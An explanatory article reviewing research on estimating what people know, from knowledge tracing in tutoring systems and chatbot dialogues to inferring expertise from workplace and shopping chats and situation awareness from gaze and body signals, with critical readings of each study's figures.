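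### Better predictions of the next answer

In 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which replaced the four probabilities with a neural network. The network is trained on other pupils' records and uses a pupil's past answers across all skills to predict the next one. It can pick up patterns that Bayesian knowledge tracing leaves out, such as success at one skill predicting success at another. Later versions use attention, which lets the network weight some past answers more heavily than others.

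These networks usually predict better, but they estimate the probability that the pupil's next answer will be right, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that she has the skill. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared the two methods on four sets of records and calculated how often a pupil would be allowed to move on from a skill if the program required a score of 0.80.

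| Records | AUC, Bayesian | AUC, deep | Moved on, Bayesian | Moved on, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US school maths | 0.567 | 0.750 | 89% | 11% |
| Korean test preparation | 0.571 | 0.628 | 57% | Under 1% |
| Australian database course | 0.514 | 0.772 | 67% | 100% |
| Taiwanese school maths | 0.508 | 0.701 | 99% | 5% |

A school that switched to the better predictor but kept the same threshold would hold back most of the US pupils it had been letting through. In the worked example, a pupil who certainly had the skill would still slip one time in ten, so her probability of answering correctly could never exceed 0.9. A program that required a probability of 0.95 would keep her practising forever. There is also reason to doubt the Bayesian figures, since in two of the four cases the model predicted answers barely better than chance.

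Setting a separate threshold for each model would make the decisions more sensible, but it would not show which model estimated pupils' understanding more accurately, because these records contain no independent measure of understanding. *KeenKT* (2025), which introduces another neural method, follows the usual practice of defining ground truth as whether the pupil got the next question right. A network can improve on that measure by learning which questions are hard or which pupils are careless.

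Two pupils might each have a 70% chance of getting the next question right, one because she knows the method but rushes, and the other because she uses a trick that works on most questions of that type. The same prediction would be accurate for both, but they need different teaching. To tell them apart, a tutor would have to ask a question they would probably answer differently, such as one where the trick fails.

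### Tracing knowledge in conversation

When a chatbot tutors a pupil through open conversation, the pupil may reply with half a calculation, a question or a request for an easier problem, so the chatbot doesn't get a clear record of right and wrong answers. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to mark each reply and list the skills it required. They then trained a smaller model, a version of Llama 3.1, to predict from the conversation so far whether the next reply would be right.

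They had 153 conversations between real pupils and Khanmigo, the education organisation Khan Academy's AI tutor, and 2,823 between human tutors and pupils simulated by a language model. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, added almost 2,000 conversations between real pupils and tutors on Eedi, a maths platform. They also changed the method to produce separate estimates of the pupil's ability, θ, and the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d:

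probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

Here α controls how sharply the probability changes as ability moves above or below difficulty. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Conversations | Deep knowledge tracing | Language model | Language model with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils, Khanmigo | 0.532 | 0.658 | Not tested |
| Real pupils, Eedi | 0.547 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
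| Simulated pupils | 0.631 | 0.760 | 0.766 |

The language models did clearly better than the older method because they could read what the tutor was about to ask. In one conversation, a pupil correctly found the distance between two points, but the model predicted that she would get the next, harder question wrong, and she did. But the predictions for real pupils were only moderately good. On the Khanmigo conversations, the language model was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% for always predicting a right answer. Adding difficulty to the model made little difference. The version with difficulty did slightly better on simulated pupils, but this lead may not be real, since Scarlatos and colleagues had originally reported 0.767 for the version without it.

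All the methods did best on the simulated pupils, who are the least useful guide to what a person knows. Scarlatos and colleagues doubted that simulated pupils learn like real ones, so they left them out when checking whether estimated mastery rose with practice. Among the 15 most common skills in the Khanmigo conversations, estimated mastery rose for five, fell for five and stayed about level for the other five. The researchers attribute the falls mainly to short conversations in which a pupil kept failing until the end.

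The ground truth in these experiments also came from a language model, GPT-4o. Three former maths teachers reviewed its marking of 30 conversations and, on average, accepted 93% of its marks. GPT-4o could not see the tutor's response to the last reply in a conversation, and it marked only 76% of those replies correctly.

Separating ability from difficulty is meant to give teachers an estimate they can interpret. In Huang and colleagues' main example, a pupil tries to read a diagram of a bar divided into four boxes. She gets four of five replies wrong, but her estimated ability rises at every turn, from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning with the tutor's help. The estimate could equally be one that tends to rise as a conversation goes on, and nobody gave her a separate test to distinguish the two explanations. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) proposes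 the more practical standard of whether the estimate changes what the tutor does.

Training on pupils' answers seems to matter a great deal. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) asked four language models without such training to predict answers from real pupils' records. Always predicting a right answer scored 51.3%, and the best model scored only five percentage points higher. Llama 3.3 correctly predicted 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones, so a tutor relying on it would miss most struggling pupils. All four were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

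### When somebody else supplies the answer

Every method so far assumes that the answers come from the pupil. Pupils have long been able to submit answers they didn't work out themselves, for example by asking for hints until the program gives the solution, but AI chatbots have made this much easier. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the pupils who lack the skill now paste the question into a chatbot that always gets it right. A pupil without the skill would then answer correctly with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Before the learning step, a right answer should raise the estimate from 0.4 to only 0.5, but a program that still used a guess probability of 0.2 would raise it to 0.75.

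Correcting the guess probability would not fully solve this. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats lucky guesses as independent, but a pupil who copies one answer will probably copy the next, so a long run of right answers would still count as strong evidence of mastery. Examining the work may not help either, since *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that a student who delegated an assignment and one who learned from it can hand in indistinguishable work.

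The best evidence that this is happening on a large scale comes from ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million users a year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In separate data from a college placement test, response times to word problems also fell, but only when the test was unsupervised.

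They then looked at questions that the placement test had assigned at random, so that the platform's own estimates did not affect who received them. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If half of students used to get a question right, these changes would bring the share to about 43% with supervision and 65% without. A program using only the unsupervised answers would estimate that students were getting better at word problems.

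The decline under supervision is the less certain of the two main findings, because it rests on 6,698 answers and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also could not see who used AI, and they measured study time and test results in different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. However, the pattern agrees with a randomised experiment they cite, in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores by 48% during maths practice but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without it.

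Supervising every practice session would be expensive. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that students can't easily paste into a chatbot, such as the graph tasks. They add that this will become harder as AI systems learn to read images and operate a browser for the student.

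## Estimating what people know from ordinary messages

People write far more ordinary messages than test answers, and language models can read these messages in bulk. An engineer might ask a colleague for a file, or a shopper might tell a chatbot what sort of camera she wants. Nobody marks such messages right or wrong, and people write them to get something done, so any evidence they contain about what the writer knows is incidental.

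### How people show that they have understood

People who talk to each other also need evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of getting it "grounding". The speaker and listener try to establish that the listener has understood, so that both can treat what was said as part of their common ground (the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share). Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don and Michael, who are arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. Don can't treat the plan as settled just because he has sent it. If Michael doesn't reply, Don may telephone.

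Michael could show that he has understood by nodding or continuing to listen if they are face to face, by saying "OK", or by taking a relevant next step, such as asking whether Don has booked a table. The next step is usually better evidence than an "OK", as with the operator in the chemical plant. Traum and Heeman (1996), who studied how speakers take turns, treat a reply that builds on the previous speaker's words as a sign that those words were adequate. If the reply ignores them, something may have been missing from what the previous speaker said.

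"OK" is weaker partly because it can mean that Michael has heard, has understood, agrees or wants Don to go on. Silence is ambiguous too, since Michael may be waiting for the rest of the message.

Brennan describes Don and Michael as trying to reach the belief that they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. For a restaurant booking, an "OK" may be enough. This makes the conversation harder to interpret for anyone who reads it later for a different purpose. Colleagues stop giving each other evidence of understanding once they have enough for themselves, and have little reason to mention what they all already know. If everyone in an office knows that Priya wrote the billing software, they may never mention it in their messages.

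### Who knows what in a company's chat

Watanabe and Ishimaru tried to recover this sort of information from a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They had 27,188 messages from 43 people in 94 channels, covering April 2017 to November 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. For each person, a program collects the messages from every channel the person has joined and splits them into pieces short enough for a language model to read.
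2. The model lists the skills, technologies and other key terms that it connects with that person. It scores each term 2 if there is strong evidence that the person knows it, 1 if there is some evidence and 0 if there is not enough.
3. The program averages the scores across channels.
4. The person rates their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the model's estimates.

Twenty-seven of the 43 people rated themselves. The table shows how far each model's estimates were from these self-ratings on the 100-point scale.

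| Model | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 | 30.0 |

The results don't include a simple guess for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether these errors are large. If people's ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would have been off by about 26 points on average, which is better than five of the seven models. If the ratings had clustered around 80, always guessing 80 would have done even better. But if most people had rated themselves near 0 or near 100, always guessing 50 would have done much worse than any of the models. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

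Reading more messages did not help much. Participants had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each, and Watanabe and Ishimaru checked the effect of volume only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its errors tended to be large for people who had written very little, but among the rest, even ten times as many messages brought no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that many messages are brief acknowledgements, small talk or arrangements, and that people know things they rarely discuss at work. The self-ratings may be another reason. Two equally skilled people might rate themselves 60 and 80, and the model cannot work out which of them is more modest from messages about their work, however many it reads.

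Participants rated only terms that a model had found in the messages, so the study measured how well the models assessed those skills but not how many skills they missed. For example, if an employee knew a lot about tax law but never mentioned it, a model that left it out would not score any lower.

The scoring also treats missing evidence as ignorance. A model gives 0 when it has too little evidence to judge, but the comparison counts this as an estimate that the person knows nothing. Someone who gets 2 for Python in a technical channel and 0 in a social one averages 1, even though the social channel was unlikely to show what she knew.

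Watanabe and Ishimaru hope to build a tool that recommends experts, but they measured only the size of the model's errors, not whether it ranked people correctly. The ranking matters more to a new employee who wants to know whom to ask, because a model that scored everybody 20 points too low would still pick the right colleague.

### A test instead of a self-rating

Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026), in *RecQuest*, wanted shopping chatbots to distinguish novices from experts. They tested people's knowledge instead of relying on self-ratings. Ordinary shopping conversations are poor evidence of expertise, because people tend to talk about well-known products and features. The researchers therefore gave each participant a story about somebody's needs, such as photographing distant birds from uneven trails. Participants had to talk to a chatbot to find the one product that best fitted those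 needs, and got a £1 bonus if they succeeded.

This produced 515 conversations about bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. Before the conversation, each participant judged whether a series of factual statements about the product type were true and said how sure they were. The researchers called the lowest-scoring fifth novices, the highest-scoring fifth experts, and the remaining 60% or so intermediate.

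The most accurate program, a text classifier called ModernBERT that the researchers had trained on 310 of the conversations, put 52.4% of people in the right group. It strongly favoured the answer "intermediate", but giving that answer for everyone would have been right about 60% of the time.

Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it rewards a program for ignoring the novices and experts. The researchers also used macro-F1, which gives the three groups equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best score was 0.382, from the language model Llama 3.3. With these group sizes, always answering "intermediate" would score 0.25 and random guessing about 0.31. The conversations may have contained some usable evidence of expertise, but the programs found little of it. Apart from ModernBERT, the researchers tested only Llama models and GPT-4.1 mini, all well behind current systems.

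The differences between novices and experts were small. Experts mentioned 9.0 specific features per conversation, such as disc brakes, and novices mentioned 6.8. Kostric and colleagues consider this strong support for their hypothesis that experts talk about features and novices about how they will use the product. But experts also sent slightly more messages, and longer ones (17.3 words against 14.0), so they wrote about a third more words in total. They mentioned features at almost the same rate per word as novices. A program that counted technical terms would therefore largely measure how much people write. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that talkativeness, fluency and personality could all be mistaken for expertise.

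Participants had also rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts before the test, and these ratings matched their scores only weakly. Some who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly. This casts further doubt on the self-ratings used as ground truth in the Slack study. Those ratings may be more reliable, though, because people can probably judge how well they know a tool they use at work more easily than whether they are experts on cameras.

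Kostric and colleagues also argue for the test because it predicted success at the task. Experts by test score found the right product 40.4% of the time and novices 35.9%, whereas self-described experts did worse than self-described novices (36.4% against 44.4%). This argument is weaker because the two groups defined by the test had only about 100 people each, so a gap of 4.5 points could easily be chance.

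### The same remark from an expert and a beginner

An observer who already has an idea of how much someone knows will read their messages differently. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe this with a version of Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The first term on the right is the probability that this person would use these words to express that meaning. The second is the probability that this person would mean it at all, and it depends on how knowledgeable the observer thinks the person is. Wu and Cai use Λ for the probability that the person means the sort of thing a knowledgeable speaker would mean. Otherwise, all meanings are equally likely:

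P(meaning) = Λ × P(meaning, for a knowledgeable speaker) + (1 − Λ) × (an equal share for every meaning)

They give the example of a medically nonsensical remark, which is more surprising from an experienced physician than from a first-year student. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the writer's knowledge can matter. Suppose the message is "The antibiotic should clear the virus." Antibiotics don't work on viruses, so either the writer believes something false or she meant to write "infection". Someone who meant "virus" would write this message with probability 0.9, and someone who meant "infection" would write it by mistake with probability 0.02. There are ten possible meanings, and nobody who meant any of the other eight would write it. A knowledgeable writer would mean "infection" half the time and "virus" never.

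| | Physician (Λ = 0.99) | Student (Λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of meaning the false claim, before the message | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Probability of meaning the true claim, before the message | 0.496 | 0.34 |
| Probability that she meant the false claim, given the message | 8% | 84% |

An observer who is sure that the writer is a physician will therefore treat the remark as a slip and may miss a real gap in her knowledge, as Davidson's charitable interpreter might. Wu and Cai hold Λ fixed while the observer interprets a message, and leave it to other theories to explain how people revise it. An observer can avoid this mistake by allowing that the writer could be either the physician or the student. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the remark raises the probability that she is the student to about 80%.

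Experiments suggest that people read the same sentence differently depending on who they think produced it. Wu and Cai describe experiments in which Italian participants read statements they could not check, such as "butterflies do not see gray", and thought them more likely to be true when a foreigner had supposedly made them. In another experiment, when readers thought a language model had written a sentence, their brains responded less to an implausible word but more to a grammatical error. Wu and Cai take this to mean that readers trust a language model's grammar more than its knowledge. They developed their own model partly to explain results like these, and they chose the values of Λ in their illustrations instead of measuring them, so their model still needs to be tested on new predictions.

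The model separates what a person knows from how reliably they put it into words. Someone writing in a second language may choose the wrong word and still know the subject well. An observer who judges expertise by polished writing would underestimate them. Kostric and colleagues recruited only people whose first or primary language was English, so their results can't show how often this happens.

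Writers also adjust to their readers. In a 1987 experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark, people described postcards of New York to a partner. They used only place names if they thought the partner was a New Yorker, and gave fuller descriptions if not. A long description in plain words therefore doesn't show that the writer doesn't know the technical term. An expert who mostly helps newcomers may look like a novice in a chat log.

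### Explanations that fit the user

An assistant that misjudges what a user knows will explain too much or too little. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants for this with simulated users who learn during the conversation. The program breaks a question into concepts and records which ones a person must grasp before others. At the start, the simulated user is unaware of some concepts, struggles with some, partly understands others, and knows the rest well. A good explanation moves a concept up one level, unless the user lacks the concepts it depends on. Too many unfamiliar ideas at once slow learning, and the user never forgets anything. The researchers know exactly what each user understands at every point only because they wrote these rules.

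To compare the simulation with real people, the researchers collected 705 conversations. They used a ten-question test to sort participants into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. Participants then discussed either competition maths problems or specialist questions with several assistants, which differed in how they explained things or which language model they used. Where the results from real people differed clearly between two assistants, the researchers checked whether the results from simulated users differed in the same direction.

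They agreed in 27 of 37 comparisons for maths (73%) and 26 of 35 for specialist questions (74%), where chance would give 50%. Agreement was highest for novices, including all 13 maths comparisons, but was no better than chance for intermediate maths users.

This is some evidence that the simulation can predict which assistant a group of people will do better with or prefer. But the comparisons used group averages, and most of the measures were people's own ratings, so the results are not evidence that a simulated user knows what a real person would know at the same point in a conversation. The simulated users were also more thorough than real ones. In maths, they engaged with 71–78% of the relevant concepts, compared with 48–56% for real people.

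Tracking what the user learns may not have added much either. The simulation agreed with real people on overall quality in 77% of 22 comparisons. A simpler simulated user, whose recorded knowledge never changed, agreed in 73%, one comparison fewer.

User satisfaction, like a reply of "OK", is poor evidence of understanding. In the real conversations, maths participants who gave higher ratings tended to have learned slightly less, as measured by tests before and after each conversation (a correlation of −0.27 across 123 people). The pattern was stronger among intermediate users, so it did not arise only because advanced users had little left to learn.

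Lee and colleagues ran nine assistants with the simulated users. When the user was a novice, 65% of the concepts the assistants explained were wasted, because the user lacked the background or was already overloaded. When the user was advanced, 89% of the concepts explained were ones the user already knew well. The 89% figure suggests that assistants often treat people as knowing less than they do. But simulated advanced users start out knowing most of the concepts, so almost any full explanation would include many they already knew.

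Real advanced users did not seem especially bothered by repetition. In the two maths studies, they rated how well the explanations fitted their level at 5.9 and 6.5 out of 10 on average, while novices gave 3.4 and 5.0. Repetition may therefore do less harm than explanations that are too advanced. Leaving things out could be worse than repeating them. If an assistant mistakes a nurse for a layperson and omits the clinical detail, she may not get the information she needs, and she has fewer chances to show that she would have understood it.

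### How people react to being inferred about

An assistant that remembers past conversations can also carry an old estimate of what a user knows into new ones. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier fact out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg, then asks for help planning his commute. The best model they tested handled only 55.2% of the questions correctly. The scenarios concern people's circumstances, but what people know also changes without their saying so. Someone who asked beginners' questions about statistics in January may have finished a course by June.

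Users rarely see what an assistant has inferred, or could infer, about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and shows them to that person. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. The inferences covered identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals, but not expertise, so people might react differently to an estimate of how much they know. The participants were also very familiar with AI and had agreed to let a research tool read their conversations, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most people.

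The participants were mostly curious. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated their interest at 4.3 and how upset they felt at 1.7, and their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Many objected less to the inferences themselves than to not having realised that the system could make them.

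Participants thought 77% of the inferences were accurate, and some of the mistakes came from reading too much into a message. One person had pasted in a job description, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had made a single request, which the system took as evidence of a lasting habit. An assistant could misjudge expertise in the same way, by assuming that a user knows what is in a document she pasted in, or that she is a beginner because she once asked a basic question.

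Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

People wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences, but they were often content for accurate ones to exist as long as they could limit who used them. They rated their comfort at 3.8 out of 5 if the AI company used an inference to improve its own conversations with them. This fell to 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside companies whose software would act on the user's behalf.

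## Estimating awareness from gaze, movement and body signals

A pilot or driver may send no messages during the few seconds when it matters most what they have noticed. An observer can still collect telemetry, such as where they look, how they move and how fast their heart beats. Researchers have mostly used such data to estimate situation awareness, which is a human operator's grasp of what is happening in a task. (The similar term "situational awareness", applied to an AI model, means the model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in.)

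### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the important things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, wrote questions for each level about a simulated aircraft's fuel system. (Their Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.)

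- **Perception:** Is this pump switched on?
- **Comprehension:** Is the fuel level in this tank rising? To answer, the pilot must know which pumps fill and drain the tank, and which of them are running.
- **Projection:** Will the tank be below its lower limit in 30 seconds if nobody changes the pumps?

An eye tracker records only where a pilot looked, so an observer has to infer even the first level of awareness, whether she noticed what she looked at. She can look at a pump's indicator without noticing that the pump is off, and she can notice that it is off without realising that a tank is draining.

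The standard way to measure all three levels is the freeze probe, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. An experimenter pauses a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions about the situation. Moens and colleagues report an analysis of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because one display was better than another. The best-known version of the method detected the difference in 85.5% of these studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended.

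Researchers can't pause a real aircraft in flight or a car in traffic. Pausing can also interfere with what they want to measure. If a driver has been reading while the car drives itself and suddenly has to take over, a pause interrupts the driver's hurried effort to work out what the traffic is doing. Freeze probes also test memory as well as awareness, as *Measuring Driver Perception* points out. A driver might brake for a cyclist but forget the cyclist before being asked.

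Researchers can question an operator while the task continues, but Moens and colleagues report that the main technique of this kind detected only 64% of expected differences. Operators can look up the answer on their displays, and in six of 15 studies the questions worsened performance or increased workload. *Measuring Driver Perception* instead describes questioning drivers about a left turn after they had parked, which is safer but gives them more time to forget.

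A program that learned to predict the answers to freeze probes from sensor data could avoid these problems. Researchers could train it in a simulator, where they can ask the questions, and then use it where they can't.

### Six sensors in a flight simulator

Smith and colleagues tested this on 31 people using simplified piloting tasks designed by NASA. Participants watched dials and warning lights, steered when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies on instruction and moved fuel between tanks. The 24-minute session was split into 12 trials of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. After each trial, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn at random from a bank of 91.

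Six sensors recorded their eye movements, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance (which rises with sweating), electrical brain activity (EEG) and blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

The researchers adjusted the scores for difficulty. If 90% of participants got a question right, a correct answer added 0.1 points and a wrong answer subtracted 0.9. Six yes-or-no questions are still a crude measure, because someone who guesses will get three right on average. To reduce the noise, the researchers averaged each score with those from the trials before and after it. This left 300 scores for each level.

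They trained a program on 80% of the data and had it predict the scores in the other 20%, repeating this with a different fifth of the data each time. They measured its success by Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their average)

A perfect program would have a Q² of 1. One that always predicted the average score would have a Q² of 0, and one that did worse than that would have a negative Q².

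The sensors produced so many measurements that a program could easily find patterns that were only coincidences. To check for this, Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores, pairing each set of recordings with the score from a different trial, and retrained the program. They did this 50 times.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
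| Direct, shuffled scores | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Sensor fusion | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Sensor fusion, shuffled scores | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The direct models used the most useful measurements, selected from all six sensors at once. The sensor-fusion models made a separate prediction from each sensor, then combined the predictions, giving more weight to sensors whose predictions had fitted the training data well.

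None of the 50 shuffled versions matched the real one at any level, so the recordings contained some information about the scores. But the predictions were rough. The direct model for comprehension was no better than always predicting the average, and even the best total in the table, 0.41, means typical errors were only about 23% smaller than that approach would give. Smith and colleagues say their direct models may not yet be useful for intervening while someone is working.

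It is also unclear whether the program detected changes in awareness. Each fifth of the data included every participant, so the program always made predictions about people who were also in its training data. If the participants who breathed slowly happened to score well, the program could use breathing to identify the good scorers without detecting when any of them lost track of the situation.

The shuffled scores do not rule this out, because shuffling across the whole group removes any link between a person and a typical score, as well as any between a moment and a score. Shuffling each person's scores only within that person's own trials would have been a better test. Smith and colleagues did test candidate models on left-out participants when choosing between them, but the published figures do not measure how accurate the program would be for a new pilot.

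The averaging may also have made the predictions look better than they were. Neighbouring scores from the same person shared two of their three trials, so the scores the program had to predict often shared trials with scores it had trained on.

Another possibility is that the program partly measured how busy people were. Moens and colleagues warn that body signals also vary with workload and stress. In this experiment, some trials had twice as many events as others, to produce a range of awareness. If busy trials raised people's heart rates and made them lose track of events, heart rate would predict awareness in the simulator. But it would wrongly suggest low awareness in a pilot who was busy and knew exactly what was going on.

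### From looking to noticing

Gaze is the most widely used of these signals and the most directly tied to particular objects. A pilot's gaze might show which dial she missed, which her heart rate can't. But the evidence that gaze measures awareness is mixed. Of ten studies in Moens and colleagues' review that compared eye tracking with freeze probes, only four found a significant correlation.

Many systems for cars track where the driver is looking and check which of the objects detected ahead the gaze falls on. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) explains why this method misjudges what drivers notice. Drivers detect most objects with their peripheral vision, so they notice many things they never look at directly. They can also miss an object that is almost in line with the one they are looking at but nearer or farther away. Gaze also doesn't show what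 a person hears, as *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* notes about a medical simulation.

A study that estimates drivers' awareness from their gaze is limited by the accuracy of its ground truth. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) recorded the gaze of 23 people watching driving videos, then asked other people to watch where each viewer had looked and judge what the viewer was aware of. The researchers trained a program partly on these judgements and partly on the assumptions that people tend to become aware of what they look at and that this awareness fades. Because the judges also had to rely on gaze, if a viewer had stared at a pedestrian while thinking about something else, both the judges and the program could have wrongly counted the viewer as aware of the pedestrian.

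Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, used people's gaze in a driving simulation to score all three levels of their awareness. The scores correlated with how well people drove, but good driving is not the same as awareness, since a driver may see a hazard and still brake badly, or miss one and avoid it by luck.

*Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) tested what people had taken in from driving videos. Researchers paused the videos, showed participants the same road without the traffic, and tried to predict their answers from their gaze.

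*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) used data from 32 people who each watched 33 simulated clips from the driver's seat of an automated car. After each clip, participants rebuilt the scene by placing the other vehicles on the road and saying whether each was going faster or slower than their own. The researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

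Predictions of these scores based only on eye tracking had an average error of 0.096, only slightly lower than the 0.102 of a much simpler method. Their correlation with the scores was much higher, at 0.719 compared with 0.361, so the correlation alone makes them seem more accurate than they were.

The program may also have been measuring how long each clip lasted. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds, and people did worst after the one-second clips. The most useful eye measurement was the number of times a person's gaze rested on the rear-view mirror, which can't happen many times in one second. Time spent watching is relevant to a real driver who has to take over, but a car could measure it without tracking mirror glances.

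People who looked at the road more often tended to have lower scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this left them less time to check the mirrors. A system that treated eyes on the road as a sign of awareness would therefore have misjudged some of these people.

### Noticing an emergency

The information that an augmented-reality headset displays over the wearer's view can distract them from what is behind it. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with people practising chest compressions on a mannequin. The headset showed how deep and fast the compressions were. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit, simulated with coloured water or foam.

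The headset dimmed to block the view once the participant reacted or five seconds had passed. The researchers then asked what had happened, what it meant and what the participant planned to do. They counted awareness as good only if the participant had noticed the incident, understood it and formed a sensible plan that matched their behaviour. Thirty people had two trials each, and awareness was good in 36 of the 60 trials.

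The researchers trained a program to predict these labels from seven seconds of eye movements. It was right 83.0% of the time for people whose data had not been used in training, which is a harder test than Smith and colleagues used. A simple statistical model was right 76.4% of the time, and always predicting good awareness would have been right about 60% of the time. Participants with good awareness made longer and faster eye movements and spent less time looking at the virtual display.

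These eye movements all preceded the incident, so they could not show whether the participant had seen the blood. The program predicted whether the participant would notice the incident and deal with it. Such a prediction could be useful for a headset that removes some of its display when the wearer becomes too absorbed in it, but it does not estimate what the wearer already knows.

The program also had few examples of people who noticed an incident without understanding it. In 19 of the 24 trials with poor awareness, the participant did not notice the incident or did not correctly identify what they saw. In the other five, they noticed it but misunderstood it, made an unreasonable plan or failed to follow their plan. One participant saw blood, said they did not know what had happened, and continued the compressions. Five trials are too few to show whether eye movements can reveal these failures.

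The researchers had also planned a third incident, in which a virtual ambulance approached with its siren on. Participants were supposed to find it and hand over the patient, but only one of the 36 people originally recruited tried to locate it. Most had heard the siren and thought it meant the trial was over. The researchers excluded these trials because they could not label them sensibly. Even so, the trials illustrate well how people can perceive something and misunderstand it.

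### A robot that tracks what someone has seen

A robot across the room usually can't see exactly where a person is looking, but it may be able to tell where the person has been. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses where a person has been to estimate where they think the objects in a house are. In the paper's simulated scenario, a person leaves a tidy house and returns to find that most of the objects have moved. A robot follows the person through the rooms.

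The robot keeps two maps, one of where it thinks the objects are and one of where it thinks the person believes they are. Both start with the tidy layout, and the robot updates them as follows:

1. It uses its camera to identify objects and work out where they are.
2. It matches each observed object to one of the same type on its own map, choosing the matches that make the total distance moved as small as possible. It then updates their positions.
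3. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable at that distance.
4. It selects the objects from its own map that should be in the person's field of view with no wall in the way. It updates the person's map with these, using the same matching method.
5. If it loses sight of the person, it works out a plausible route between the two places where it saw them, and adds what they would have seen along the way.

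The matching in step 2 can go wrong. Suppose the robot remembers one mug on the kitchen table and another on the sofa, and then sees a mug on a desk near the kitchen. It will assume the kitchen mug has moved. If somebody brought the mug from the sofa instead, the robot's map will be wrong about both the table and the sofa until it looks again.

Kolb and colleagues measured the error by comparing the robot's map of the person's beliefs with the simulated person's actual beliefs. For each type of object, they paired positions on the two maps to minimise the total distance between them, then added the totals for all types and divided by the number of objects. The average error was about 0.36 metres per object. This average could include large individual errors, since a robot that placed nine objects perfectly and a tenth 3.6 metres away would get the same result.

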